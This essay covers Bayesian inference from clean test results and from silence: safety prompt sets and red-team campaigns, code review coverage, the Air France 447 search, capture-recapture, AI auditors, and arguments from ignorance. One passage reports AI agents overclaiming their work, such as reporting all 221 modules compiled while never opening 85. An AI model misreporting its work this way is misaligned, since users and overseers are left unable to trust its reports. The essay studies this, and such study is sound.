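Suppose a tester gives a model 520 prompts, the number in the widely used AdvBench, to compare two hypotheses: that it answers such prompts harmfully one time in 1,000, or one time in 2,000. If no answer is harmful, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is (0.999 / 0.9995)^520, or 0.77. A tester who began with even odds would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 44 percent. Even at the higher rate, the model would give no harmful answers in 59 percent of such tests, so this result is more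 likely than not under either hypothesis.

The same result is strong evidence about common harms. If the two rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the likelihood ratio is 0.07, so a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by almost 14. In both cases the tester can also report the exact bound that the rule of three approximates, which is 0.57 percent for 520 prompts.

The ratio is 0.77 partly because it is hard to tell a small rate from half that rate. But comparing a rate of one in 1,000 with a model that never answers harmfully gives a ratio of 0.59, which is still weak evidence. In Kaur's original comparison, dividing the odds by ten takes 458 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1 percent, 4,602 if it is 0.1 percent and 46,049 if it is 0.01 percent. Kaur concludes that, for the rarest harms, testers should stop asking for longer lists of prompts.

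Testers can also raise s instead of n in the formula for repeated checks. Kaur imagines a campaign by skilled attackers that would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, it divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, as much as about 4,400 failed fixed prompts would at the rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. The 90 and 10 percent figures are made up for illustration. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, testers would have to try the campaign on a model they already know can do the harmful thing, and Kaur reports that almost no laboratory publishes that rate. Kaur also warns that the attackers' hundred probes count as a single trial, because each probe depends on how the model answered the last one.

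A large set of prompts can still be narrow. Kaur compared the wording of two standard sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 queries from real users, and found that the standard prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A clean result on the standard prompts is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use. The comparison doesn't show how well those prompts represent real attacks, because most of the users weren't trying to do harm.

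### Looking in more places

Suppose a program has ten modules, a fault is equally likely to be in any of them, and a reviewer checks six with a sensitivity of 0.9. With a prior of 30 percent for the whole program, each module has a 3 percent chance of containing the fault. The reviewer finds nothing. This could happen in three ways:

- The fault is in one of the four unchecked modules, with probability 4 × 0.03 = 0.12.
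- The fault is in a checked module and the reviewer missed it, with probability 6 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.018.
- There is no fault, with probability 0.70.

These add up to 0.838. The probability of a fault is now 0.138 / 0.838, or 16.5 percent, and 87 percent of that probability lies in the unchecked modules. The probability of a fault in each unchecked module has risen slightly, to 3.6 percent, while for each checked module it has fallen to 0.4 percent.

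If the reviewer has time for a second round, checking the other four modules lowers the probability of a fault much more than rechecking the same six. Rechecking the six, with an independent chance of catching what the first round missed, lowers it only to 14.8 percent, and even a perfect recheck would leave it at 14.6 percent. Checking the other four for the first time lowers it to 4.1 percent. If a check covers a share c of the places a fault could be and catches a fault there with probability s, its miss rate is 1 − cs, which cannot fall below 1 − c however good the check is.

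A rater therefore needs to know what the reviewer read, and AI reviewers do not always make this clear. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares what AI agents told their users with records of what the agents had done. One agent reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program. This was true, but it had never opened 85 of them, so its coverage was about 62 percent, close to that of the reviewer above. It missed two of the four planted defects. In another case, an agent wrote that it had evaluated a backlog of 210 issues, but it had opened only 24 of the 519 files and found none of the three planted problems.

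Dividing a search into smaller parts helps it find more. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed over 18 months, and asked AI agents to look for bugs in the code from before the fixes. Agents that audited a whole project in one session reported only a handful of bugs and found less than 1 percent of those that the maintainers later fixed. The agents found roughly ten times as many when each project was split into small groups of files and each group had its own session.

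People searching for lost ships and aircraft use the same arithmetic as in the example of the ten modules. They divide the sea floor into cells and give cell i a probability p_i of holding the wreck. If a search would have found a wreck in that cell with probability d_i, then after the search fails, the cell's new probability is

p_i(1 − d_i) / Σ p_j(1 − d_j)

where the sum runs over all the cells. Cells that nobody searched have a d of 0, so they gain probability from the ones where the search failed.

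On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic with 228 people on board. French investigators concluded that it must have crashed within 40 nautical miles of its last known position. For 31 days, ships listened for the acoustic beacons attached to the plane's two flight recorders. Sonar searches followed in August 2009 and the spring of 2010, but none of these efforts found the wreck. The investigators then commissioned a map of where the wreck was likely to be, which Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*.

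The analysts combined three ways of guessing the location into a prior, then lowered the probability of each place that an earlier search had covered. They assumed that sonar would have found the wreck with probability 0.9 where the ships had used it, and that listening for the beacons would have found it with probability 0.77. The 2011 search began near the center of the circle, where their map still showed a high probability, and found the wreck within a week.

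The ships listening in 2009 had already passed over that spot but heard nothing, because both beacons had apparently failed in the crash. The statistician A. H. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had crossed off the area as already searched. They also succeeded because they returned with sonar, which did not depend on the beacons.

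### Faults that no check can see

If the beacons were dead, every further pass by a listening ship would miss the wreck for the same reason. Checks on code can fail together too. Suppose a share b of all faults is invisible to every check in use, perhaps because the AI systems that wrote and reviewed the code misread the specification in the same way. This is a *shared blind spot*. The checks are independent for the remaining faults and catch each with probability s, so the miss rate after n checks is

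m = b + (1 − b)(1 − s)^n

The second term shrinks toward zero as the checks accumulate, but the first never changes. If b is 0.2 and s is 0.5, ten clean checks leave a 7.9 percent probability of a fault, about 190 times the 0.04 percent without the blind spot. A thousand more checks would not noticeably lower the 7.9 percent.

Not knowing the sensitivity has a similar effect. Suppose a rater thinks that a check's sensitivity is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the first clean result counts for as much as it would if the sensitivity were known to be 0.5. But if the check missed a fault the first time, its sensitivity is probably 0.1, and it will probably miss the fault again. The chance that n runs all miss a fault is the average of 0.1^n and 0.9^n, which is higher than 0.5^n whenever n is more than 1. The table compares the three cases, starting from the same 30 percent.

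| Clean checks | Sensitivity 0.5, independent | One fault in five invisible | Sensitivity either 0.9 or 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6% | 20.5% | 17.6% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 14.6% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 7.9% | 7.0% |
| 20 | below 0.001% | 7.9% | 2.5% |

Repeating a search enough times makes up for uncertainty about its sensitivity, as long as the sensitivity isn't zero. Planting faults also reduces that uncertainty, but it helps less with blind spots, because people can only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of.

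Stone and colleagues allowed for a blind spot in one of the failed searches. Aircraft had looked for floating debris for almost six days before finding any. According to standard tables of what an air crew can see, such a long delay was so unlikely that the analysts suspected something had gone wrong with the search. They guessed there was a 70 percent chance that it had been useless for most of that time. They therefore set the probability of missing debris from a given place to 0.7 + 0.3q, where q is the probability that a working search would have missed it. This is the formula above with b equal to 0.7.

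Stone and colleagues were less careful with the beacons. Their detection probability of 0.77 allowed for the possibility that both beacons were dead, which by their figures had a 16 percent chance. But they then multiplied a location's miss rate by 0.23 for every ship's track within range, as if whether the beacons were working was independent from one pass to the next. Two tracks bring the miss rate down to about 5 percent by this method, when it should never fall below 16 percent, because no number of passes can detect dead beacons. They had enough doubts to draw a second map, which assumed that the beacons were not working, and on that map the wreck was in an area of high probability.

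*Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (Stone, 2014) repeats that the right method would have been to calculate the probabilities of beacon failure and wreck location jointly. In an invented example, the wreck has a 50 percent chance of being in the area where the ships listened, the beacons have a 20 percent chance of both being dead, and working beacons in that area would be heard nine times in ten. When the ships hear nothing, the chance that the wreck is there falls to 22 percent, and the chance that the beacons are dead rises to 31 percent. Listening again without success would lower the 22 percent only to 17 percent. Searching without success using sonar instead, if it detects nine wrecks in ten, would lower the 22 percent to less than 3 percent.

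Even a tiny blind spot matters when people want to be extremely sure. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from cryptography, which needs large prime numbers. The Rabin-Miller test looks for signs that a number is not prime, and a program accepts the number if the test finds none. Each round detects a non-prime with a probability of at least 75 percent, so 64 rounds should let one through at most once in 2^128 attempts. But a memory error can flip a single bit of the program and make it accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this at 2.6 × 10^−13 for a program that stays in memory for a month, which is more than 2^80 times the error rate expected from 64 rounds. More rounds would not reduce this risk, but error-correcting memory would.

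Checks can also partly overlap. Test prompts often come in families of paraphrases, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. For families of ten with a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so Kaur's 520 prompts would provide about as much evidence as 274 independent ones.

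### Agreement that becomes suspicious

When searches share a blind spot, further clean results eventually stop helping. Gunn and colleagues show that further agreement can even reduce confidence. Their main example is a police line-up. Experiments suggest that a witness picks out a guilty suspect about 52 percent of the time, and they estimate that a witness picks out an innocent suspect about 13 percent of the time. They suppose that one line-up in a hundred is biased, for instance because the suspect looks different from the others, and that 90 percent of witnesses then pick the suspect, guilty or not.

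If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, three witnesses who all pick the suspect raise the probability of guilt to about 94 percent. The probability then falls as more witnesses agree, to only about 52 percent with thirteen. Witnesses are so unreliable that thirteen would almost never agree in a fair line-up, even about a guilty suspect, so their agreement is mainly evidence that the line-up was biased. Gunn and colleagues find the same idea in the Talmud's rule that a defendant went free if all the judges of the Sanhedrin condemned him. Their model is idealized, since real line-ups can be slightly biased and real witnesses may talk to each other.

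A long run of clean checks can become suspicious in the same way, but only if the checks sometimes raise false alarms. If they never do, right functions pass every time, and a run of passes is what a rater should expect. Real reviewers, however, do complain about correct code. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all wrong functions and objects to one right function in ten, independently each time, and there is a 1 percent chance that the review system is broken and passes everything. If the probability of a fault starts at 30 percent, nine clean reviews in a row lower it to 1.3 percent. After twenty it has risen again to 3.2 percent, and after forty to 15 percent. A working reviewer would almost certainly have objected to something in forty reviews, even if the code was fine, so the rater should by then suspect that the reviews are not really happening. The rater could soon find out by submitting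 a function with a known fault.

### Estimating how many faults are left

When reviewers do find faults, the overlap between their findings can show how many they have probably missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark them and let them go, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults. If the second reviewer also found half of all faults, the total is about 20. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 / 6. Together the reviewers found 16 different faults, so about 4 remain.

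The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If the program also has 5 faults that neither reviewer could find, the counts and the estimate of 20 stay the same, but the true total is 25 and 9 faults remain. Differences in difficulty also make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 10 easy faults that each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 10 hard ones that each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 10 faults, and about 8 of them are the same. The estimate is then about 12 instead of 20, so the reviewers will believe they have found nearly everything when about 8 faults remain.

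Two AI reviewers are likely to have this problem. Paina and colleagues compared repeated runs of one AI model with each other and with the bugs that maintainers fixed. Among bugs of the same type, the runs overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes. The ten models they tested also reported similar types of bugs, in a different mix from what maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic and wrong comparisons made up 19 percent of the bugs that agents reported and 10 percent of those that maintainers fixed. Incompletely handled inputs made up 8 percent of the reported bugs and 18 percent of the fixed ones. Blind spots don't explain all of this, because maintainers choose which bugs are worth fixing, and a panel of AI judges confirmed most of the agents' other findings as real. But estimating the remaining faults from the overlap between two such runs will give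 a number that is too low.

*Context Engineering* (2026) applies the method to two AI systems, one that built a piece of software and one that audited it. The auditor found 12 faults and the builder found none. With no overlap, the usual formula divides by zero, so the paper uses Chapman's correction, which adds 1 to each count before multiplying and dividing, then subtracts 1 from the result. This gives a total of 12, which implies that no faults remain. But when the builder finds none, the corrected formula always returns the auditor's own count, whatever share of the faults the auditor caught. The paper also reports an audit in which 16 of 19 distinct findings came in the first round. It takes the decline in later rounds as a sign that two or three rounds find nearly everything, but a shared blind spot would produce the same decline.

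A release decision may depend less on how many defects remain than on how many users will encounter one. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) estimate this from test users' reports by dividing the number of defects that appear in exactly one report by the number of reports. If most reports describe defects that other users have already found, the next user will probably not find a new one. When they simulated a program with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1 percent, and the true chance of encountering an unreported defect averaged 7.7 percent.

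The paper calls the estimate a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In the simulation with 50 reports, it was at least as high as the true chance just 57 percent of the time. The estimate also depends on users noticing what went wrong. If a program returns a wrong number without warning, users may run into the defect every day and never report it.

### Twenty readings by AI auditors

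Dong (2026) measured how much repeated readings by AI models add in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. An AI model wrote short Python functions to a specification and could see some of the tests. Dong collected 110 functions that passed these tests but failed a larger hidden set, and 150 that passed both. A model from a different company then read each function eight times, with the specification and the visible tests but not the hidden ones. The faults in the 110 functions are harder to find than most, since the visible tests had already missed them.

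One reading flagged 10.7 percent of the faulty functions. If the readings had been independent and every faulty function equally likely to be flagged, eight readings would have flagged about 60 percent. They flagged 30.0 percent. The eighth reading still added 1.93 percentage points. This gain equals the number of faulty functions that exactly one of the eight readings flagged, 17, divided by 8 × 110. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also use the count of things seen once.

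Pooling twenty readings from three families of models raised the share to 48.2 percent. But twelve of the extra readings added much less than twelve independent ones would have. Eight came from a model of the same family as the one that wrote the code, with settings that made it give nearly the same verdict every time. Together, those eight readings brought its total only 1.8 points above that of its first reading. Rereading code with such a model adds little, just as passing over the dead beacons again does.

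More readings also brought more false alarms, so this section's simplifying assumption no longer holds. The eight readings flagged 16.0 percent of the correct functions, and the twenty flagged 36.0 percent. The likelihood ratio for a function that no reading flagged is therefore 0.70 / 0.84, or 0.83, after eight readings and 0.518 / 0.64, or 0.81, after twenty. If a rater starts with a 30 percent probability of a fault, a clean result lowers it to 26.3 percent after eight readings and 25.8 percent after twenty. The twelve extra readings found many more faults but made a clean result only slightly stronger evidence that a function is correct.

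Changing the auditor's instructions increased detection more than repeating the reading did. When Dong added one sentence telling the auditor to look for what the visible tests did not cover, the number of faulty functions it flagged in one reading rose from 10 to 25, out of a subset of 56. Flags on correct code also seemed to rise, by 12.5 points, but the sample was too small to be sure.

All twenty readings missed 57 of the 110 faulty functions. Adding three more model families, for forty readings in all, reduced this to 32, so other models did not share some of the first three families' blind spots. For 44 of the 57, two AI raters judged that the specification did not settle what the hidden tests required. One of these raters had also run the study, and no human checked their judgments. If the raters are right, most of the missed faults were undetectable because the auditor lacked the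 information it needed. More readings of the same specification would not have supplied that information, but asking the person who wrote it might have.

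## When a source's silence counts as a no

So far the searcher has examined the thing itself, such as the code or the sea floor, but it is often easier to look something up. Suppose you want to know whether the 13:00 train from London King's Cross to Newcastle stops at Hatfield. The timetable does not list Hatfield among the stops, so you conclude that the train does not stop there. The timetable does not state this, but you can infer it because the railway lists every stop.

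Hahn and colleagues, who take the example from Walton, explain it by the source's *epistemic closure*, the degree to which it would contain the fact in question if that fact were true. A current timetable has almost complete closure, and a newspaper archive has much less. Epistemologists also use the phrase for an unrelated principle, that anyone who knows one thing and believes a second because it follows deductively from the first also knows the second (Alspector-Kelly, *Epistemic Closure*).

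### From databases to arguments

Programmers worked on this kind of inference before argument theorists took it up. A railway database lists only the stations where each train stops, because nobody wants to enter the hundreds where it does not. Under *negation as failure*, a rule that Keith Clark analyzed in 1978, a program that cannot prove a statement from its database treats the statement as false. The closed-world assumption, which Raymond Reiter studied in the same period, justifies this step: the database is assumed to contain every relevant truth. The program's answer is provisional. If someone adds Hatfield to a train's stops, the program has to withdraw its earlier answer that the train does not stop there, whereas adding premises to a deductive proof never overturns the conclusion.

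In 1988 Benoît de Cornulier discussed the same inference when it starts from a person's own lack of knowledge. In the example that Hinton quotes from him, someone concludes that it is not raining because they do not know that it is raining. The inference is good if the person is standing in a field but bad if they are in a windowless office.

In 1992, Walton pointed out the parallel between databases and arguments from ignorance, and gave two patterns for such arguments. If we know the body of knowledge is closed, the conclusion follows deductively. If we can only treat it as closed enough for the purpose at hand, the conclusion is a presumption that later evidence may overturn. Walton also gave a case where the inference fails. Some of Aristotle's works are lost, so we cannot conclude that he never discussed a subject just because the surviving works do not mention it.

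Many sources are incomplete but have fewer gaps than the works of Aristotle. Someone who has searched the whole house for a red sock can be certain that it is lost, and someone who has checked only the drawer and the washing machine can be fairly certain. We need a measure of how much an incomplete source's silence should count.

### A yes, a no or nothing

Someone who consults a source on a question may get a yes, a no or no answer. For example, a speaker who truthfully says "I didn't say you were rude" may have said that you were polite or may never have mentioned your manners. By contrast, a check that either raises an alarm or passes the code has only two outcomes.

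Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, developed a model of closure with these three outcomes. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, set it out in full. Write h for the claim, e for a source that affirms it, ¬e for a source that denies it and n for a source with nothing on the subject. If h is true, the probabilities of the three outcomes add up to 1, and the same holds if h is false. The probability of silence is therefore whatever remains after the yes and the no:

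P(n | h) = 1 − [P(e | h) + P(¬e | h)]

Silence then works like any other evidence:

P(h | n) / P(not h | n) = [P(h) / P(not h)] × [P(n | h) / P(n | not h)]

A source's silence (n) lowers belief in a claim (h) only when P(n | h) is lower than P(n | not h), and raises it when P(n | h) is higher. A train timetable that doesn't list Hatfield is an extreme case. If the train stopped there, the timetable would certainly list it, so P(n | h) is 0 and the probability of a stop drops to 0 as well.

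A source's silence can be uninformative even if the source records nearly every fact of some kind. Suppose that 10 percent of a hospital's patients have a drug allergy, and that nurses write down 95 percent of these allergies. If the nurses leave the space blank for everyone else, a blank lowers the probability of an allergy from 10 percent to 0.6 percent. Now suppose they also write "none" for 95 percent of the patients who have no allergy. The space is then blank for 5 percent of patients with an allergy and 5 percent of those without, so a blank leaves the probability of an allergy at 10 percent. The hospital records allergies equally well in both cases, but in the second a blank mostly means that nobody asked. Similarly, if a code reviewer marks correct functions as well as faulty ones, an unmarked function is probably one that the reviewer did not read.

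### Smith and the picnic

The three outcomes also show when an opposite-polarity argument is sound. In an example from Hahn and colleagues, you ask the organizer of a staff picnic whether your colleague Smith is coming, and the organizer answers that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. If you conclude that Smith will come, your argument has the same form as the ghost believer's.

Suppose you think beforehand that Smith will come with a probability of 0.6. People who are coming do not need to reply and never do, while a share r of those who are not coming send word. If Smith has sent no word, then

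P(coming | no word) = 0.6 / [0.6 + 0.4(1 − r)]

If nobody who stays away sends word, r is 0 and the probability that Smith will come remains 0.6. It rises to 0.75 if half of those who stay away send word, and to 0.94 if nine in ten do. If all of them do, silence makes it certain that Smith will come. So an argument from "nobody has reported that not X" to "X" is stronger the more reliably people report that not X when it is true, and with ghosts, r is close to 0.

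Hahn and colleagues describe a slightly different picnic, where people are supposed to reply either way. They argue that the more people have replied, the more confident you should be that Smith is coming. Whether this is right depends on what the organizer knows. Suppose nine in ten people reply, whether or not they are coming. If the organizer knows only that the inbox contains no refusal from Smith, the probability that he is coming is again 0.94, because the inbox may well contain an acceptance. But if the organizer knows there is no message from Smith at all, the probability stays at 0.6, since people who are coming and people who are not are equally likely to have forgotten to reply. If nine in ten of those coming reply but only half of the others do, the missing message lowers the probability to 0.23.

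An organizer who had received an acceptance would probably have told you that Smith was coming. The roundabout answer therefore suggests that Smith has not replied, and it is weaker evidence that Smith will come than the absence of a refusal would be by itself.

Whether such an argument takes a positive or negative form depends partly on wording. Hinton imagines students who conclude that their class is going ahead because they have seen no evidence that it is not. They could equally well say that they have seen no evidence of a cancellation. In that wording, they are looking for a trace of an event, such as an email or a notice on the board. Hinton expects that people will usually agree more readily that a thing's existence would leave evidence than that its non-existence would. The picnic and the class are exceptions because people make a point of announcing refusals and cancellations.

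### Catalogs, timetables and secret treaties

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people see these differences. They wrote arguments about four topics, each with a source that might be more or less complete: a library's electronic catalog and whether a book is on the shelf, a timetable and whether a train stops at a station, a patient's medical notes and whether the hospital has carried out part of a routine procedure, and a newspaper archive and whether two countries have a secret treaty. Each topic came in four versions. For the treaty they were:

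- An article says that the treaty exists, so it exists.
- No article says that the treaty does not exist, so it exists.
- An article says that the treaty does not exist, so it does not exist.
- No article says that the treaty exists, so it does not exist.

Seventy-two undergraduates at Cardiff University rated the arguments on a scale from 0 to 10. Each student saw only one of the four versions of each topic, because reading all four would have confused them.

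The students rated both kinds of argument from silence below the plain positive argument. The opposite-polarity version averaged 3.36, so they did not dismiss it altogether. They rated it lower than the ordinary argument from silence for the hospital and the timetable, but the two ratings did not differ significantly for the newspaper archive. For the library, they rated the opposite-polarity version higher. "The catalog doesn't say that the book is not there, so it is there" averaged 6.16, while "the catalog doesn't say that the book is there, so it is not" averaged 4.0.

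Hahn and colleagues conclude that the opposite-polarity form is no more a fallacy in itself than the ordinary one, and the reversal supports this conclusion. If people judged these arguments by their form, the order should have been the same for every topic. The model also offers a natural explanation for the library case, although the paper does not give one. Libraries keep careful track of books on loan, so a reader can expect the catalog to show when a book is out, as in the picnic example when r is high.

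However, the experiment does not test the model's numbers. Nobody asked the students how complete they thought each source was, so we cannot check whether their ratings followed their own views on closure. The 72 students were also divided among four versions, so each topic's average comes from only 18 people. Showing that a rating is above 0 proves little, because the scale starts at 0.

### Damned by faint praise

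People, unlike timetables, choose what to mention. If a mathematics teacher's reference letter says only that a student is polite and punctual, the reader will probably think less of the student's mathematics, even though both remarks are positive. Harris and colleagues argue that the letter's omission of mathematical ability is a second piece of evidence. The teacher must know whether the student is good at mathematics and would want to say so if he were, so the reader makes an unspoken argument from ignorance. The omission can therefore lower the reader's estimate without violating the Bayesian principle that evidence in favor of a hypothesis, however weak, should never lower its probability.

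In their experiment, 95 Cardiff undergraduates read a university application from an invented student, James Driver, who wanted to study mathematics at Newcastle. They rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him, read a reference, and rated him again. One group read a reference from the teacher who had taught James mathematics throughout his last two years of school, which said that he was punctual and always did his best to look smart. A second group read the same praise from a personal tutor who met James once a term. A third group read a strong recommendation of his mathematical ability from the teacher, gave a rating, and then read the remark about punctuality.

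The model predicts that the faint praise will do harm only in the first group. The tutor would probably not mention James's mathematics whether he was good at it or not, and in the third group the teacher had already praised it. The results roughly matched this prediction. The teacher's faint praise lowered the ratings when it stood alone and raised them when it followed the strong recommendation. The tutor's faint praise had no reliable effect.

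The third group's result goes against some psychologists' theory that people average each new item with what they already believe. If so, a mild compliment after a glowing recommendation should lower the rating more than it would by itself, but it raised the rating.

Harris and colleagues also asked the students how likely the referee would be to call James a good mathematician, call him a bad one, or say nothing about his mathematical ability, supposing first that he was good and then that he was not. From these answers they calculated what the second rating should have been for each student who had read only the faint praise. The predictions correlated with the actual ratings at r = 0.43. This was a hard test, because the model had no free parameters and they compared it with individual ratings instead of averages. Still, a correlation of 0.43 means the predictions account for only about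 18 percent of the variation in the ratings. Some of that could come from the students' first ratings alone, since students who thought well of James beforehand would tend to think well of him afterward.

Other details weaken the evidence. The students rated whether Newcastle should accept James, but the probabilities they gave were about whether he was an intelligent and resourceful mathematician. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that these are different hypotheses, and offer the correlation only as an indication. The difference between the teacher and the tutor was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. And of the 62 students with usable answers, all but four thought silence more likely from the referee of a bad mathematician. Most of the students who read the tutor's letter must therefore have thought so too, and by the inequality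 alone they should have marked James down. The theory can still be right if they thought the tutor's silence only slightly more likely in that case, but then its prediction depends on the size of the ratio and not just its direction.

A later version of the account, *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013), presents it as a general framework for when faint praise should backfire. According to *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023), the 2013 paper also shows that people revise their beliefs in proportion to the likelihood ratio for silence.

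Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested the same logic on a larger scale and without reference letters, which people bring many assumptions to. In their game, two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. One contestant earns a reward if a judge decides that the sticks average more than 5 inches, and the other if the judge decides they average less. Each may show the judge one stick. Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. Taken alone, the stick is weak evidence for "longer". But if it is the longest of the five, none of the other four is longer than 6 inches, and they would have to average more than 4.75 inches for all five to average more than 5.

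Barnett and colleagues asked 723 participants which stick they expected each contestant to show, and then had them act as the judge. About two thirds expected the strongest evidence first. When they saw a weak stick, their average belief in the contestant's claim was 34.7 on a scale of 0 to 100, well below the neutral 50. The average among the remaining third was 50.1. The weak stick backfired only for people who thought the contestant would have shown a better one if it existed. This is better evidence for the inference from silence than the reference letters, because Barnett and colleagues measured what each participant expected of the speaker before showing any evidence.

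A speaker may also stay silent to avoid lying. Young and colleagues model a source who wants the audience to believe something but must also be accurate. The source makes the claim it favors if the claim is true, but says nothing if the claim is false and lying would have bad consequences. A listener who knows which way the source leans can therefore take silence as evidence that the claim is false. In their first study, 325 people read about a politician who ignored a question about the government's new tax policy. Silence about whether the policy had made the country richer lowered participants' belief that it had, while silence about whether it had increased the country's debt raised their belief that it had. Both effects were larger for the finance minister than for a junior politician, and larger in parliament, where lying was illegal, than in the street. Predictions based on a separate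 group's prior beliefs explained 98 percent of the variation among the eight average ratings.

A second study, about a colleague who would not say whether a coworker had misbehaved, fitted the model less well. The results followed the model when the silent colleague was the coworker's friend. When he was an enemy who might have been glad to accuse the coworker, his silence did more to clear the coworker at a party than at an official inquiry, and more if he rarely saw the coworker at work than if he saw him daily. The model predicts the opposite in both cases. Young and colleagues suspect that participants thought the enemy was holding back out of loyalty or fear of reprisal, but they could not reproduce the ratings by adding loyalty to the model. A listener who overlooks one of a source's reasons for keeping quiet will get P(n | h) wrong.

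### A closed record and a thorough search

*Arguing from Ignorance* (Cummings 2020), a chapter on reasoning in medicine, sets two conditions for a good argument from ignorance. The body of knowledge must be complete (the closed-world assumption), and somebody must have searched it as fully as possible, using every reasonable means (the *extensive search criterion*). A timetable that is out of date or missing pages fails the first condition. A reader who skims a good timetable, or reads the wrong page, fails the second.

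The probabilities of the two conditions multiply, as coverage and sensitivity did for the program with ten modules. Suppose a source would include a claim 90 percent of the time if it were true and never if it were false, and a reader would find it there half the time. The reader then has a 45 percent chance of finding a true claim, so an unsuccessful search lowers a prior of 30 percent only to 19 percent. If the reader never missed a claim that was there, an unsuccessful search would lower the prior to 4 percent.

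Failing to find something in part of a record can be evidence that it is absent from the whole, so Cummings is too strict in holding that nothing follows from what a partial search does not find. In one of her examples, health officials in New York test 10,000 restaurant workers for hepatitis A, but the reviewers read only 2,500 of the results. If 20 of the workers were carriers and the 2,500 results were a random quarter, the chance that they would include no carrier is about 0.3 percent. Finding none would therefore be strong evidence against there being 20 or more carriers, but weak evidence against there being just one, whom the reviewers would miss three times in four. In Cummings's example, however, the reviewers read only the results from the north of the city, and those could all be negative while an outbreak spreads in the south.

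Premature closure is the mistake of treating a record as complete before anyone could have completed it. Cummings's main example is the breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). In 2010 the French regulator found that the company had been filling implants with an unapproved silicone gel. British regulators had the gel tested for toxicity, including damage to genes, and all the results were negative. On December 23, 2011, the French government recommended that women have the implants removed as a precaution. The same day, Sally Davies, England's Chief Medical Officer, told women not to worry unduly, because there was no evidence of a link to cancer or of an increased risk of rupture. By Cummings's count, Davies's press statement and a letter to doctors contained six such "no evidence" statements. In June 2012 an expert group reported that PIP implants were about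 two to six times as likely as others to rupture or leak.

Davies's reassurance combined two arguments of very different strength. The tests of the gel might have revealed a cause of cancer, and the regulators had also reviewed the available evidence on cancer in women with implants, so the failure to find a link was some evidence against one. But as Cummings points out, toxicity tests could not have shown how often the implants ruptured. Their results would have been the same whether or not the implants were prone to rupture, and the inquiry that could answer that question had not yet reported.

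A record can also be open because too little time has passed. When bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease, appeared in British cattle in the 1980s, the authorities encouraged people to keep eating beef because there was no evidence that humans could catch it. Diseases of this kind take years to produce symptoms, so doctors would have seen no human cases in the early months whether or not people could catch it. It later turned out that they could. Cummings asks whether ten, twenty or thirty years without a case would have been enough. If closure comes in degrees, we do not need to pick a date. As more of the people exposed pass the point at which they would have become ill, seeing no cases despite transmission becomes less likely, so the silence becomes stronger evidence each year that humans cannot catch the disease.

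Cummings suggests that readers who cannot examine the evidence themselves look for signs of closure in how people report it, such as how many people were exposed and for how long. She considers it reasonably certain, for example, that a pesticide in wide use for 50 years is harmless if there is no evidence that it has made anyone ill. Such signs can mislead, since wide use reveals harm only if somebody compares the health of those exposed with that of others. Her example of water fluoridation is better because Public Health England made that comparison. In 2014 it reported that it had found no evidence of harm after comparing rates of hip fracture, cancer, Down's syndrome births and deaths in fluoridated areas with those in other areas. About six million people lived in the fluoridated areas, and many of the schemes had run for over 40 years.

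A closed record of studies is also different from a closed record of facts. Cummings describes a systematic review, a survey of all the research on a question, which found no evidence from randomized trials that speech therapy helps children with a certain speech disorder. She calls the inference that the therapy doesn't work strongly warranted, because randomized trials are high-quality evidence. But even if the reviewers found every study, the lack of evidence counts against the therapy only if those studies would probably have shown a benefit if there were one.

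### Does a complete list leave any ignorance?

Hinton thinks theorists have overstated the importance of closure. Suppose you have a list of every football World Cup winner and conclude that Poland has never won because it is not on the list. Hinton does not consider this an argument from ignorance, because you have all the relevant information. He thinks the premises "A is not known to be in the data" and "A is known not to be in the data" differ so much that they probably make different kinds of argument. Oaksford and Hahn count both as arguments from ignorance because they share a form.

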